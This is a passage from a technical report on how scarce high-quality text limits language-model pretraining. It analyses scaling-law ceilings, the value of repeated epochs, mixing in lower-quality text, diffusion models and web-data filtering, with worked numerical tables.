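If D′ = qD, the loss formula has its usual form in N and D′, and the compute constraint becomes 6ND′ = qC, so this is the ordinary problem with a compute budget of qC. A run with compute C and yield q therefore reaches the same loss as a run on good text with q times the compute, and matching a run on good text takes 1/q times the compute.

If half the tokens have a yield of 1 and half a yield of 0.3, the average yield is 0.65, and reaching the same result takes 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times the compute. For example, a compute-optimal run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 18T good tokens. With the mixture, a model of the same size needs 28T tokens, 14T of each kind, so the run uses 4T fewer good tokens but 54 per cent more compute. If the developer could not use more compute, the reducible part of the loss would be about 7 per cent higher.

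This result is more robust than the fixed-text ceiling because the substitution assumes only that C = 6ND and that loss depends on model size and effective data. It therefore holds for any such loss formula, whatever the constants.

A developer short of good text will probably face both problems at once. It can enlarge the model, add poorer text, or do both. The next table starts from a compute-optimal run on all the good text and shows how to reach each gain with the least compute, assuming poorer text is unlimited.

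| Gain, measured as a normal scale-up | No more text | Added text with yield 0.3 | Added text with yield 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 24 times the compute | 24 times | 17 times |
| 30 times | 900 times | 90 times | 55 times |
| 100 times | Impossible | 310 times | 190 times |

For a tenfold gain, text with a yield of 0.3 saves no training compute, but it allows a smaller model. The developer could double its effective data with such text and make the model 6 times larger instead of 24 times, using almost the same training compute. The smaller model would take a quarter of the compute to run. For a thirtyfold gain, the poorer text cuts training compute by a factor of ten, and gains beyond the ceiling are impossible without it.

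But the supply of poor text is limited. Starting from 300T tokens of good text, a hundredfold gain at a yield of 0.3 would require processing about 10,000T tokens of poor text. That is more than three times the estimated stock of the whole web, including private platforms, so most of it would have to be repeated or machine-generated.

### How far the results depend on the constants

The exponents come from small training runs, and different runs give different values. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit raises the text exponent from 0.28 to 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026) fitted the formula to models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters trained on FineWeb, and again to models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a much more heavily filtered version. Videau and colleagues fitted both the standard formula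 and their own version, which adds an exponent, to the same set of Meta's training runs. The extra exponent applies to the sum of the penalties, so it cancels out of the ceiling calculation, but adding it changes the fitted values of α and β.

| Source of the exponents | α | β | Cost of a tenfold gain | Cost of a thirtyfold gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 24 times | 900 times | 50 times |
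| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 22 times | 530 times | 56 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues, FineWeb | 0.30 | 0.43 | 16 times | 130 times | 150 times |
| Lovelace and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu | 0.36 | 0.46 | 21 times | 450 times | 57 times |
| Videau and colleagues, standard formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 23 times | 640 times | 54 times |
| Videau and colleagues, extra exponent | 0.73 | 0.63 | Impossible | Impossible | 6 times |

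A tenfold gain requires 16 to 24 times the compute under the standard formula, which is a fairly narrow range. The compute required for a thirtyfold gain varies by a factor of seven, and the ceiling varies by a factor of three. Correcting the 2022 constants makes little difference here.

The last row is more troubling. It describes the same training runs as the row above it but adds an exponent, which made its predictions of Meta's largest held-out runs much better. If it is also right about models short of text, a developer with a fixed amount of text could never get even a tenfold gain. But the result does not carry over to other data. On the Farseer runs, adding the exponent lowers the ceiling only from about 150 to about 90. On the original Chinchilla measurements, Videau and colleagues found that the exponent was close to 1, the value at which their formula reduces to the standard one.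 The ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 150.

Even a single set of training runs doesn't precisely determine the compute needed to reach a given loss. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the usual method to fit the standard formula to four published collections of training runs, including Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstruction. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. When they extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the collection.

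Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the usual procedure missed the best fit by 2 to 180 per cent. Better fitting would not remove all of the spread. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the optimum but still differed 75-fold.

Their test kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, where the formula should be most reliable. A run on 300T tokens requires extrapolating much further, to about nine million times the compute of the largest of the nine fixed budgets in the 2022 experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more reassuring. It altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice on compute-optimal training held up. This supports the starting point of the fixed-text calculation, but not the extrapolation from it.

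### Models far too large for their text

A tenfold gain on fixed text leaves a model with 0.8 tokens per parameter, and a thirtyfold gain leaves it with about 0.02. Almost no one trains models with so little text per parameter, and the formula fits the few examples poorly. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five of the original runs from their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models trained with similar compute. Including the five runs raises the text exponent to 0.45 and the ceiling to about 70, but the formula still fits them poorly.

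In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to the fixed-text case. They limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. With standard settings, increasing model size soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each size. The loss formula cannot represent this, because in it a bigger model always has a lower loss.

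The cause was overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Kim and colleagues countered it with weight decay, a setting that continually pulls the parameters towards zero. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with model size, towards a limit of 3.43:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

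where N is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times the 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, so larger models approached the limit quickly and there was little left to gain beyond it.

They then got below this limit by training several smaller models separately and averaging their predictions, instead of training one large model. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 that a single model could reach only at infinite size. Their best estimated result, for infinitely many models of infinite size, matches what the standard method would achieve with 5.17 times as much text.

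The ceiling therefore depends on the training method as well as the text. Under the 2022 exponents, 5.17 times as much effective data would raise it by a factor of 5.17^((α+β)/α), or about 20, from fifty to a thousand. Kim and colleagues expect their improvement to persist with more text, but they extrapolate from experiments about a million times smaller than the web. The safer conclusion is that a developer cannot expect the formula's gains from enlarging the model alone, but might exceed them by changing its methods.

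A more pessimistic version of the fixed-text case now looks mistaken. Muennighoff and colleagues' extension of the loss formula to repeated text limited how many extra parameters could be useful for a given amount of text. Lovelace and colleagues traced that limit to constants taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and found that these constants fitted the newer runs badly. Re-estimating the constants from Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs raised the limit so high that it had no effect.

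### Whether yield stays constant

The rule for poorer text holds only if q is the same at every scale. Theory supports a constant q for random errors. Subramanyam and colleagues analyse a task with yes-or-no answers in which a share η of the training answers has been flipped at random. The effective data is (1 − 2η)² times the actual number of examples, so if 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, the multiplier is 0.64 at any dataset size. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found in machine translation that moderate noise shifted the loss curve without changing its slope.

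Most poor text differs from good text by more than random errors. It may be repetitive or cover few subjects, so a model could learn most of what it offers early on, and the yield would then fall as the developer used more of it. Even if the text exponent were only slightly lower for poor text, at 0.26 compared with 0.28 for good text, the yield of the poor text would drop by 15 per cent with every tenfold increase in its amount. Lovelace and colleagues' two fits show that both exponents can change with filtering, but they measured each model's loss on its own kind of text, so the fits do not give a yield.

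Averaging the yields of a mixture also assumes that each kind of text contributes the same amount whatever it is mixed with. Forum posts might be more useful in a mixture than alone if they add everyday language that textbooks lack, or less useful if they repeat what the model has already learned.

### What loss leaves out

The loss formula applies to one fixed distribution of text, with training and test text of the same kind. A developer who adds a new source to make up for a shortage changes that distribution. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that, of the factors tested, the choice of pretraining data has the largest effect on how loss on one set of texts relates to loss on others. Two models with equal loss on web pages can therefore differ on code or exam questions.

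The best way to divide compute between model size and training data also varies with the goal. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate scaling law to each of several benchmarks and finds slightly different compute-optimal models. Each skill would then have its own limit, and models could keep improving in a field with plenty of text even if general text ran short.

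Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, tried to link effective data directly to ability. They trained over 200 models of 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated effective tokens from the variety of the text and how machine-written it looked. A scaling formula using that estimate gave predictions that correlated at 0.83 with the models' accuracy on eight reasoning tasks. The predictions account for roughly 70 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models, which makes them useful for choosing data but too imprecise to show how a small change in loss would affect ability.

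At the scale where text runs out, the changes in loss are very small. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal run on 300T tokens ends only 0.022 above the irreducible loss, and an infinitely large model would reduce that gap by about half, or 0.011. Both figures are smaller than the standard error of the irreducible loss, which is 0.03. A difference of 0.011 could still matter, since Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.03 below Gopher's and Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. But the formula doesn't show how much a further reduction of 0.01 would improve a model's performance.

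## Experiments on training repeatedly on the same text

In Villalobos and colleagues' forecast, repetition raises the effective stock of good text from 100T tokens to about 400T. Before 2023, most developers trained large models for a single epoch, and the early evidence on repetition was mixed. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 study in which repeating a small fraction of the text harmed models with over 100 million parameters, and a 2023 study in which repeating carefully selected text worked better than training on randomly chosen new text.

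### The four-epoch result

The forecast's figure comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to almost 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over parts of C4, a public collection of cleaned web text. In one set of runs, they fixed the model size and the compute and varied how much of the text was new. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. In a run with 44 passes, loss began to rise partway through training.

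They summarised the results in a formula for effective data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one), and R* sets how fast repeats lose value. They estimated R* at about 15, which makes each pass worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. For 100T tokens seen four times, R is 3 and

D′ = 100T + 100T × 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 372T

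Fourteen passes use as much compute as training on 1,400T fresh tokens but are worth only about 970T, and no number of passes can be worth more than 1,600T. On average, each token processed is worth 0.93 of a fresh token over four passes and 0.69 over fourteen. To match the result of training on fresh text, a developer therefore needs 8 per cent more compute with four passes and 44 per cent more with fourteen. The forecast's average factor of 3.9 corresponds to a little over four passes, where the evidence for repetition is strongest.

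In this formula, another pass over the same text can never make the model worse. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the overfitted runs when they estimated the formula's constants.

### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues built the harm into the scaling law. They used 153 training runs with the standard weight decay of 0.1 and another 138 with ten times as much. The runs covered 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

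L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the standard formula, with every repeated token counted as new. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, because a large model can memorise a small text more easily. With P as the only new constant, the law explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58 per cent for the 2023 formula refitted to the same runs. A version with four new constants explained 99 per cent, and in that version each extra pass did more damage than the one before.

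The penalty changes the advice on how to use extra compute. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using most of it for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues found that, beyond a certain budget, a developer should train a larger model for fewer epochs. The 2023 formula also leads to larger models once its borrowed constants are corrected. Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that was optimal under each formula for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

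| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Effective-data formula | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The largest direct test, however, favoured more epochs over more parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues trained two models on 25 billion distinct tokens with over 400 times as much compute as the runs in the table, and the model with 27 per cent fewer parameters and more epochs had the lower loss. The best balance between parameters and epochs at larger scales is therefore still uncertain.

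Strong weight decay cut P by about 70 per cent, from 0.023 to 0.007. It also raised the loss of models trained for a single epoch, so it helps only when a developer repeats text heavily. With 250 million distinct tokens, the benefit began to outweigh the harm at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than a hundred times the compute-optimal budget for one pass over that text.

### How many epochs are worthwhile

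Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats by comparing each multi-epoch run with the same model trained once on the same text, and with the same model trained once on an equal amount of fresh text. This method did not require a fitted formula. The models had 23 million to 361 million parameters and processed 5 to 300 tokens per parameter.

A second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh text in every setting. Later passes lost value faster than the 2023 formula implies. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a fresh one after about five epochs, compared with about 25 under the formula. By this measure, five passes over 100T tokens would be worth 300T fresh tokens, while the formula gives 450T. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which may explain part of the difference.

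Repeated text stayed useful for longer when models were overtrained. At 300 tokens per parameter, it fell to half the value of new text only after about ten epochs. A developer who wants a small, cheap model can therefore reuse text more often than one training a compute-optimal model.

The effect of model size on the best number of epochs depends on whether the amount of text grows too. With a fixed 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed at around 4 for web text. This explains why earlier studies seemed to conflict. A developer that has used all the available web text has a fixed supply, so it should expect to train for fewer epochs as its models grow.

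The order of the repeats also matters. Replaying each portion of the text several times in a row raised loss, measured per byte instead of per token, by up to 0.46 bits. Four ordinary epochs near the compute-optimal ratio raised it by about 0.01. Repetition hurt training on code more than training on prose. After 16 epochs, the loss of a model trained on GitHub code was well above its lowest point, while the loss of one trained on books was still at its lowest.

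### Fixed text and free compute

Unlike all these comparisons, Kim and colleagues' experiments on 200 million tokens did not limit compute. They measured each method by its data saving, which is how many times as much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. Their standard method already repeated the text, and its best loss was 3.75.

The first step was regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages memorisation, in this case much stronger weight decay. The best model trained this way had 1.4 billion parameters and a data saving of 2.09. The fitted curve gives 2.29 for an infinitely large model.

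The next experiments used ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models. The models start from different random parameters and see the text in a different order, so they learn somewhat different things. The best members of a large ensemble trained for about twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay. Each one overfitted more, but averaging made up for it. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each had a measured saving of 3.75, compared with the extrapolated limit of 5.17.

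An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided this extra compute through distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, then trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over the ordinary model. When the teacher was a single model of the same size as the student, the student did better than the teacher.

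To see whether the savings would last, they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted curves of loss against the amount of text. The curves for the three methods had almost the same exponents and the same floor, which implies that the saving is the same at any scale. If a fivefold saving held for the whole web, it would delay the exhaustion of web text by just under two years, assuming demand grows as forecast.

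It would also take an impractical amount of compute. The largest models in the experiments had seven parameters for every distinct token. At that ratio, 100 trillion tokens would require models with 700 trillion parameters, and training five of them for 16 epochs would take about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, over 30,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

The methods are more practical for small, specialised collections. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained with the usual settings on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2. Reuse accounts for only part of this result. With 4 billion tokens, changing the batch size (the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model) had already raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5, and the model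 trained on 73 billion tokens was trained without this change.

### Diffusion models

Another way to get more from each token is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, using the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change on each pass, so the model has something new to predict each time it sees the same passage.

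*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from training 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs. The paper also estimates R* for each kind of model. The next table applies the effective-data formula to 100T distinct tokens, using the paper's constants and the earlier ones.

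| Source of the constant | R* | Four passes | Fourteen passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 15 | 372T | 970T | 1,600T |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 8 | 349T | 730T | 880T |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14 | 370T | 950T | 1,500T |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, autoregressive | 31 | 386T | 1,160T | 3,200T |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion | 494 | 399T | 1,380T | 49,500T |

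The choice of constant hardly changes the value of four passes, but it greatly changes the value of more than four. The last row compares repeated text with fresh text for a diffusion model, which learns less from a single pass than an autoregressive model does. In earlier single-epoch studies, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same loss.

*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage with larger models. A 1-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens matched an autoregressive model trained on three times as many. In another experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model overtook an autoregressive model of the same size on coding tests when both were trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code.

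Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) later attributed most of this advantage to weak regularisation in the autoregressive models. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, they trained models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The autoregressive model averaged 46.8 per cent on six benchmarks and the diffusion model 48.1. The autoregressive model reached 50.0 with stronger weight decay and 51.3 with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried dropout without success, but they applied it to the attention layers, where Gao and colleagues also found little benefit.

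Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gave both kinds of model strong weight decay. These are the losses for models of 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens:

| | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the results in the second column are close to a tie. Random masking still helped a little when Xu and colleagues added it to strongly regularised autoregressive models. They estimated that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it required processing every passage twice.

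Diffusion is also an unlikely remedy for a shortage of web text. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the compute at which it overtakes autoregressive training grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of text. For 100T tokens, their formula gives about 5 × 10³² FLOP, ten thousand times what a compute-optimal run on the whole effective stock would use. The figure is very rough, since Ni and colleagues saw diffusion overtake autoregressive training with about a seventieth of the compute that the formula gives for 10 billion tokens. Switching would also mean giving up training and serving systems built for autoregressive models, as *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out.

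### Sparse models and fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The evidence on sparse models is mixed. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparsity postpones the diminishing returns from repetition, based on runs of up to 16 epochs on up to 2.6 billion distinct tokens. But when Ni and colleagues trained autoregressive models for 96 epochs on 1 billion tokens, a mixture-of-experts model that used 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters at a time did worse than a dense model with 1 billion. Both results could be right if the extra parameters help at first but make memorisation easier later.

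Repetition can be more useful after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on worked examples of long reasoning, many passes over 200 examples improved reasoning more than one pass over a larger set, with the same number of training steps. A model already has most of its knowledge by this stage, so the result provides little evidence about how many times a developer can repeat web text in pretraining.

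### From small experiments to the whole web

Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion distinct tokens, and even Muennighoff and colleagues' 178 billion is less than a five-hundredth of the 100 trillion in the forecast. The results could differ with that much text, because the benefit of extra text shrinks with scale while the harm from repeating it may not.

Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model had 0.2 parameters per distinct token. Training it for four epochs instead of on fresh text raised its loss by about 0.01, which is small compared with the reduction of about 0.11 that the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts from four times as much text at that scale. A 20-trillion-parameter model that made four passes over 100T tokens would have the same ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. The simplest overfitting law predicts that repetition would raise this model's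 loss by 0.014, while four times as much text would lower it by only 0.006. Taken literally, the law implies that repeating the web four times would increase loss overall.

The law is too uncertain at that scale to be conclusive. For the same model, the version with four new constants gives an implausibly large penalty of 1.7 with standard weight decay and a negligible 0.0004 with strong weight decay. The forecast's factor of 3.9 therefore depends on regularisation working as well in frontier models as it does in small ones.

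Loss may also exaggerate the damage from repetition. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the autoregressive model's loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, but its benchmark scores kept improving until about epoch 84. Ni and colleagues likewise found that a rising loss did not always mean worse scores.

Near-duplicates within web data, by contrast, reduce the gain from extra passes. According to Wang and colleagues, developers usually find duplicates by matching strings of words, which can miss two reports of the same event. A small random sample of the web will rarely contain both reports, but a frontier dataset probably contains both, along with many others, so even one pass over it repeats some content. Suppose every passage in the 100T tokens had two close paraphrases elsewhere in the dataset, and a paraphrase taught no more than an exact copy. By the 2023 formula, four passes would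 then multiply the effective data by 3.1 instead of 3.7, and fourteen passes by 5.2 instead of 9.7.

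## Experiments on filtering and on adding lower-quality text

Developers turn a web crawl into training text by extracting the text from each page, removing duplicates, applying fixed rules, and running a classifier that picks the most useful pages. Together these steps discard most of the tokens. Two heavily filtered public datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, hold 1.3T and 3.8T tokens, while a compute-optimal run with GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute would need 56T. A developer with that much compute has to repeat the best text many times or use lower-quality text.

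### How a web corpus is filtered

Penedo and colleagues documented each step in building FineWeb from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. One step, text extraction, separates the main text of a page from its menus and code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these still contain many of the menus. Li and colleagues found that running a better extraction program on the original pages raised models' average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points.

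Penedo and colleagues then removed adult sites, non-English pages, and pages with heavy repetition or other signs of poor quality, which left 36 trillion tokens. Much of the loss at this stage is due to language, since *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only about 40 per cent of Common Crawl's documents pass the English filter.

The next step removed pages that were at least 75 per cent similar to another page. Doing this across all 96 snapshots left only 4T tokens and hardly improved the models. In one snapshot from 2013, the pages it kept were worse training text than the pages it removed. Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20T tokens. The ratio of 20T to 4T implies that FineWeb contains about five near-identical copies of an average page, so one pass over it is closer to five passes over distinct pages.

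Further rules removed pages with placeholder text, many very short lines, or few lines ending in punctuation. For FineWeb-Edu, a Llama 3 model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The team then trained a small classifier on those scores and used it to score the whole dataset. The published version keeps pages that score at least 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) gives the size of a looser version that keeps pages scoring at least 2.

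| Step | Tokens left | Share of the 36T |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, English filter and basic rules | 36T | 100% |
| Duplicates removed within snapshots | 20T | 56% |
| Further rules (FineWeb) | 15T | 42% |
| Classifier, threshold of 2 | 5.4T | 15% |
| Classifier, threshold of 3 (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3T | 4% |

Li and colleagues' pipeline starts from 240T tokens of unfiltered text in all languages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much of a sample from that pool remains after filtering. The English filter alone keeps 28 per cent of the tokens, the full set of basic rules keeps 13 per cent, and the classifier and removal of duplicates leave 2.1 per cent. The released dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps slightly less, at 1.6 per cent of the full pool, probably because a larger collection contains more duplicates.

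The looser version of FineWeb-Edu keeps 27 per cent of the 20 trillion tokens, which is within the 10 to 40 per cent range in Villalobos and colleagues' forecast. The stricter version keeps 6.5 per cent, which is below that range.

### What strict filtering gains

A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered from FineWeb by a classifier, scored 37 per cent on MMLU, compared with 33 per cent for the same model trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57 per cent and the FineWeb model 46 per cent. But the FineWeb model was better at predicting text from Reddit and general web pages.

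*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* presents benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), a method that scores each page by its similarity to practice questions from chosen benchmarks and keeps the top 10 per cent. Models trained on this selection needed 4.7 times less compute to match models trained on the whole pool, which had already been filtered with basic rules. The whole pool therefore has a yield of about 0.21 relative to the selected text, so the rejected 90 per cent must average about 0.12.

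These yields depend heavily on the test. The compute saving was 10.4 times on the easier ARC questions but only 1.8 times on WinoGrande, which tests everyday language understanding, so the same pool's yield ranges from 0.10 to 0.56. The model trained on data selected for ten benchmarks also did worse on 39 others, averaging 44.2, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on DCLM-Baseline's selection.

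*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that strictly filtered web pages can train better models than a high-quality set chosen by people, even when that set is large enough to train on. A classifier selected the pages for their resemblance to the set. This filtering improved benchmark scores but did not necessarily make the models better at predicting the high-quality text. Its benefit may come mostly from removing bad pages.

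### Repeating good text or admitting worse text

Wang and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Leo Gao in which aggressive filtering made language models worse at a wide range of tasks because the filter used a poor proxy for quality. They also describe a 2023 comparison by Marion and colleagues in which selecting documents by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts them, worked better than more complicated methods.

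Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that the best filter depends on the compute budget. They trained models to match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and a common filter that keeps the best 10 per cent. When training processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, accuracy across 18 tasks was 7.5 points higher with the filtered data. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By that point, each pair had been used about 35 times in training on the filtered data, compared with three or four times in training on the full pool.

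The crossover may come at a different point for language models. Image-caption training compares every pair in a batch with every other, so a larger pool offers many more comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that this could delay the crossover.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared two text datasets, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, which is about a tenth of the size and consists of the RefinedWeb pages that a classifier rated best. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over RefinedWeb at every budget tested, up to a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens. The result depended on weight decay. With the usual setting, ten passes gave the largest model a normalised score of 0.489 on 22 tasks, and doubling the weight decay raised it to 0.523. A single pass over fresh text of the same quality gave 0.550.

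Fang and colleagues expect the larger pool to give better results once text is much scarcer than compute, because a few passes over it would be better than very many passes over the small one. Overtraining favours the strict filter, because at higher ratios of tokens to parameters the small dataset could be repeated more times before it lost its lead.

They also tried varying the number of copies of each document. When good documents were plentiful, it worked best to use one copy of each of the top documents. When the supply was only about twice the training budget, it was better to include more documents, with more copies of the better ones. Varying the copies this way avoids having to choose between repeating a whole dataset and moving to a larger one.

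*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) supports stricter selection in a language with less text. In its experiments, 350-million-parameter German models performed better after 3.6 passes over 28 billion carefully selected tokens than after a single pass over 100 billion more varied ones.

Repeating text does less harm when it is mixed with fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models of 101 million to 805 million parameters on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text. The best number of passes over the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20. In one experiment, they varied how strictly a classifier selected the scarce text. The top 5 per cent of pages gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10 per cent did better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top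 10 per cent and 2.80 with the top 1 per cent. They measured loss on the classifier's examples of good text, which should favour strict selection.

Findings differ more on how the best number of repeats changes with the size of the scarce set. Sedova and colleagues found that about 30 passes worked best for small sets and fewer than 7 for sets 25 times larger. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of training, the best number depends mostly on how predictable the text is, with lower-loss domains tolerating more repeats, and hardly depends on how much distinct good text there is.

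### Scaling laws with a quality term

Subramanyam and colleagues tested their quality-adjusted scaling law on deliberately damaged text. Its text penalty is

B/(D^β × Q^γ)

where Q is the share of undamaged samples. They trained a small language model on 0.1 billion, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, at seven quality levels from 1 down to 0.5. In each damaged sample, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones.

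The fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. Effective data is D × Q^(γ/β), so the yield is almost exactly Q. Text with half its samples damaged was worth half as much, so the damaged samples contributed almost nothing. γ alone gives the effect of Q on the penalty, not on effective data, but the paper describes the loss of effective data as less than proportional because γ is below 1. In a similar experiment on translation, the yield at Q = 0.5 was 0.62, so damaged samples there kept about a quarter of their value. Random tokens are a crude model of poor web text, which usually consists of real sentences.

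Sedova and colleagues' law uses real differences in quality and allows for repetition as well:

D′ = D_generic + τ × D′_scarce

D_generic is the number of fresh generic tokens, D′_scarce is the value of the scarce text after repetition, and τ is how much a scarce token is worth relative to a generic one. The law also includes a direct penalty for the share of scarce text. The researchers fitted it to the first half of training and tested it on the second. For mixtures that differed in quality, it explained 71 per cent of the variation in loss, compared with 14 per cent for a law that counted repeated tokens as fresh. Using the law to choose a mixture still wasted a median of 26 per cent of the training tokens, compared with the best mixture in the experiments.

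### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1T tokens of good text and a separate pool of 10T tokens with a yield of 0.4, roughly the sizes of FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb. The table shows the effective data from each pool alone and from the best mixture, calculated with the 2023 decay formula for repeated text and R* = 15.

| Tokens processed | Good pool alone | Larger pool alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
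| 4T | 3.7T | 1.6T | 3.7T |
| 10T | 7.8T | 4.0T | 7.8T |
| 40T | 14.9T | 14.9T | 19.8T |
| 100T | 16.0T | 31.1T | 38.2T |

In a 4T-token training run, four passes over the good pool are worth more than twice as much as the same number of tokens from the larger pool. The larger pool becomes the better choice at 40T tokens, which would take 40 passes over the good pool or four over the larger one. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that length uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

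A developer who can mix the pools should start adding poorer text well before the flip. After about 15 passes over the good text, each token in another pass is worth only 0.4, the same as a fresh token from the larger pool. At 40T, the best mixture uses about 16 passes over the good pool and 2.4 over the larger one, and is worth a third more than either pool alone.

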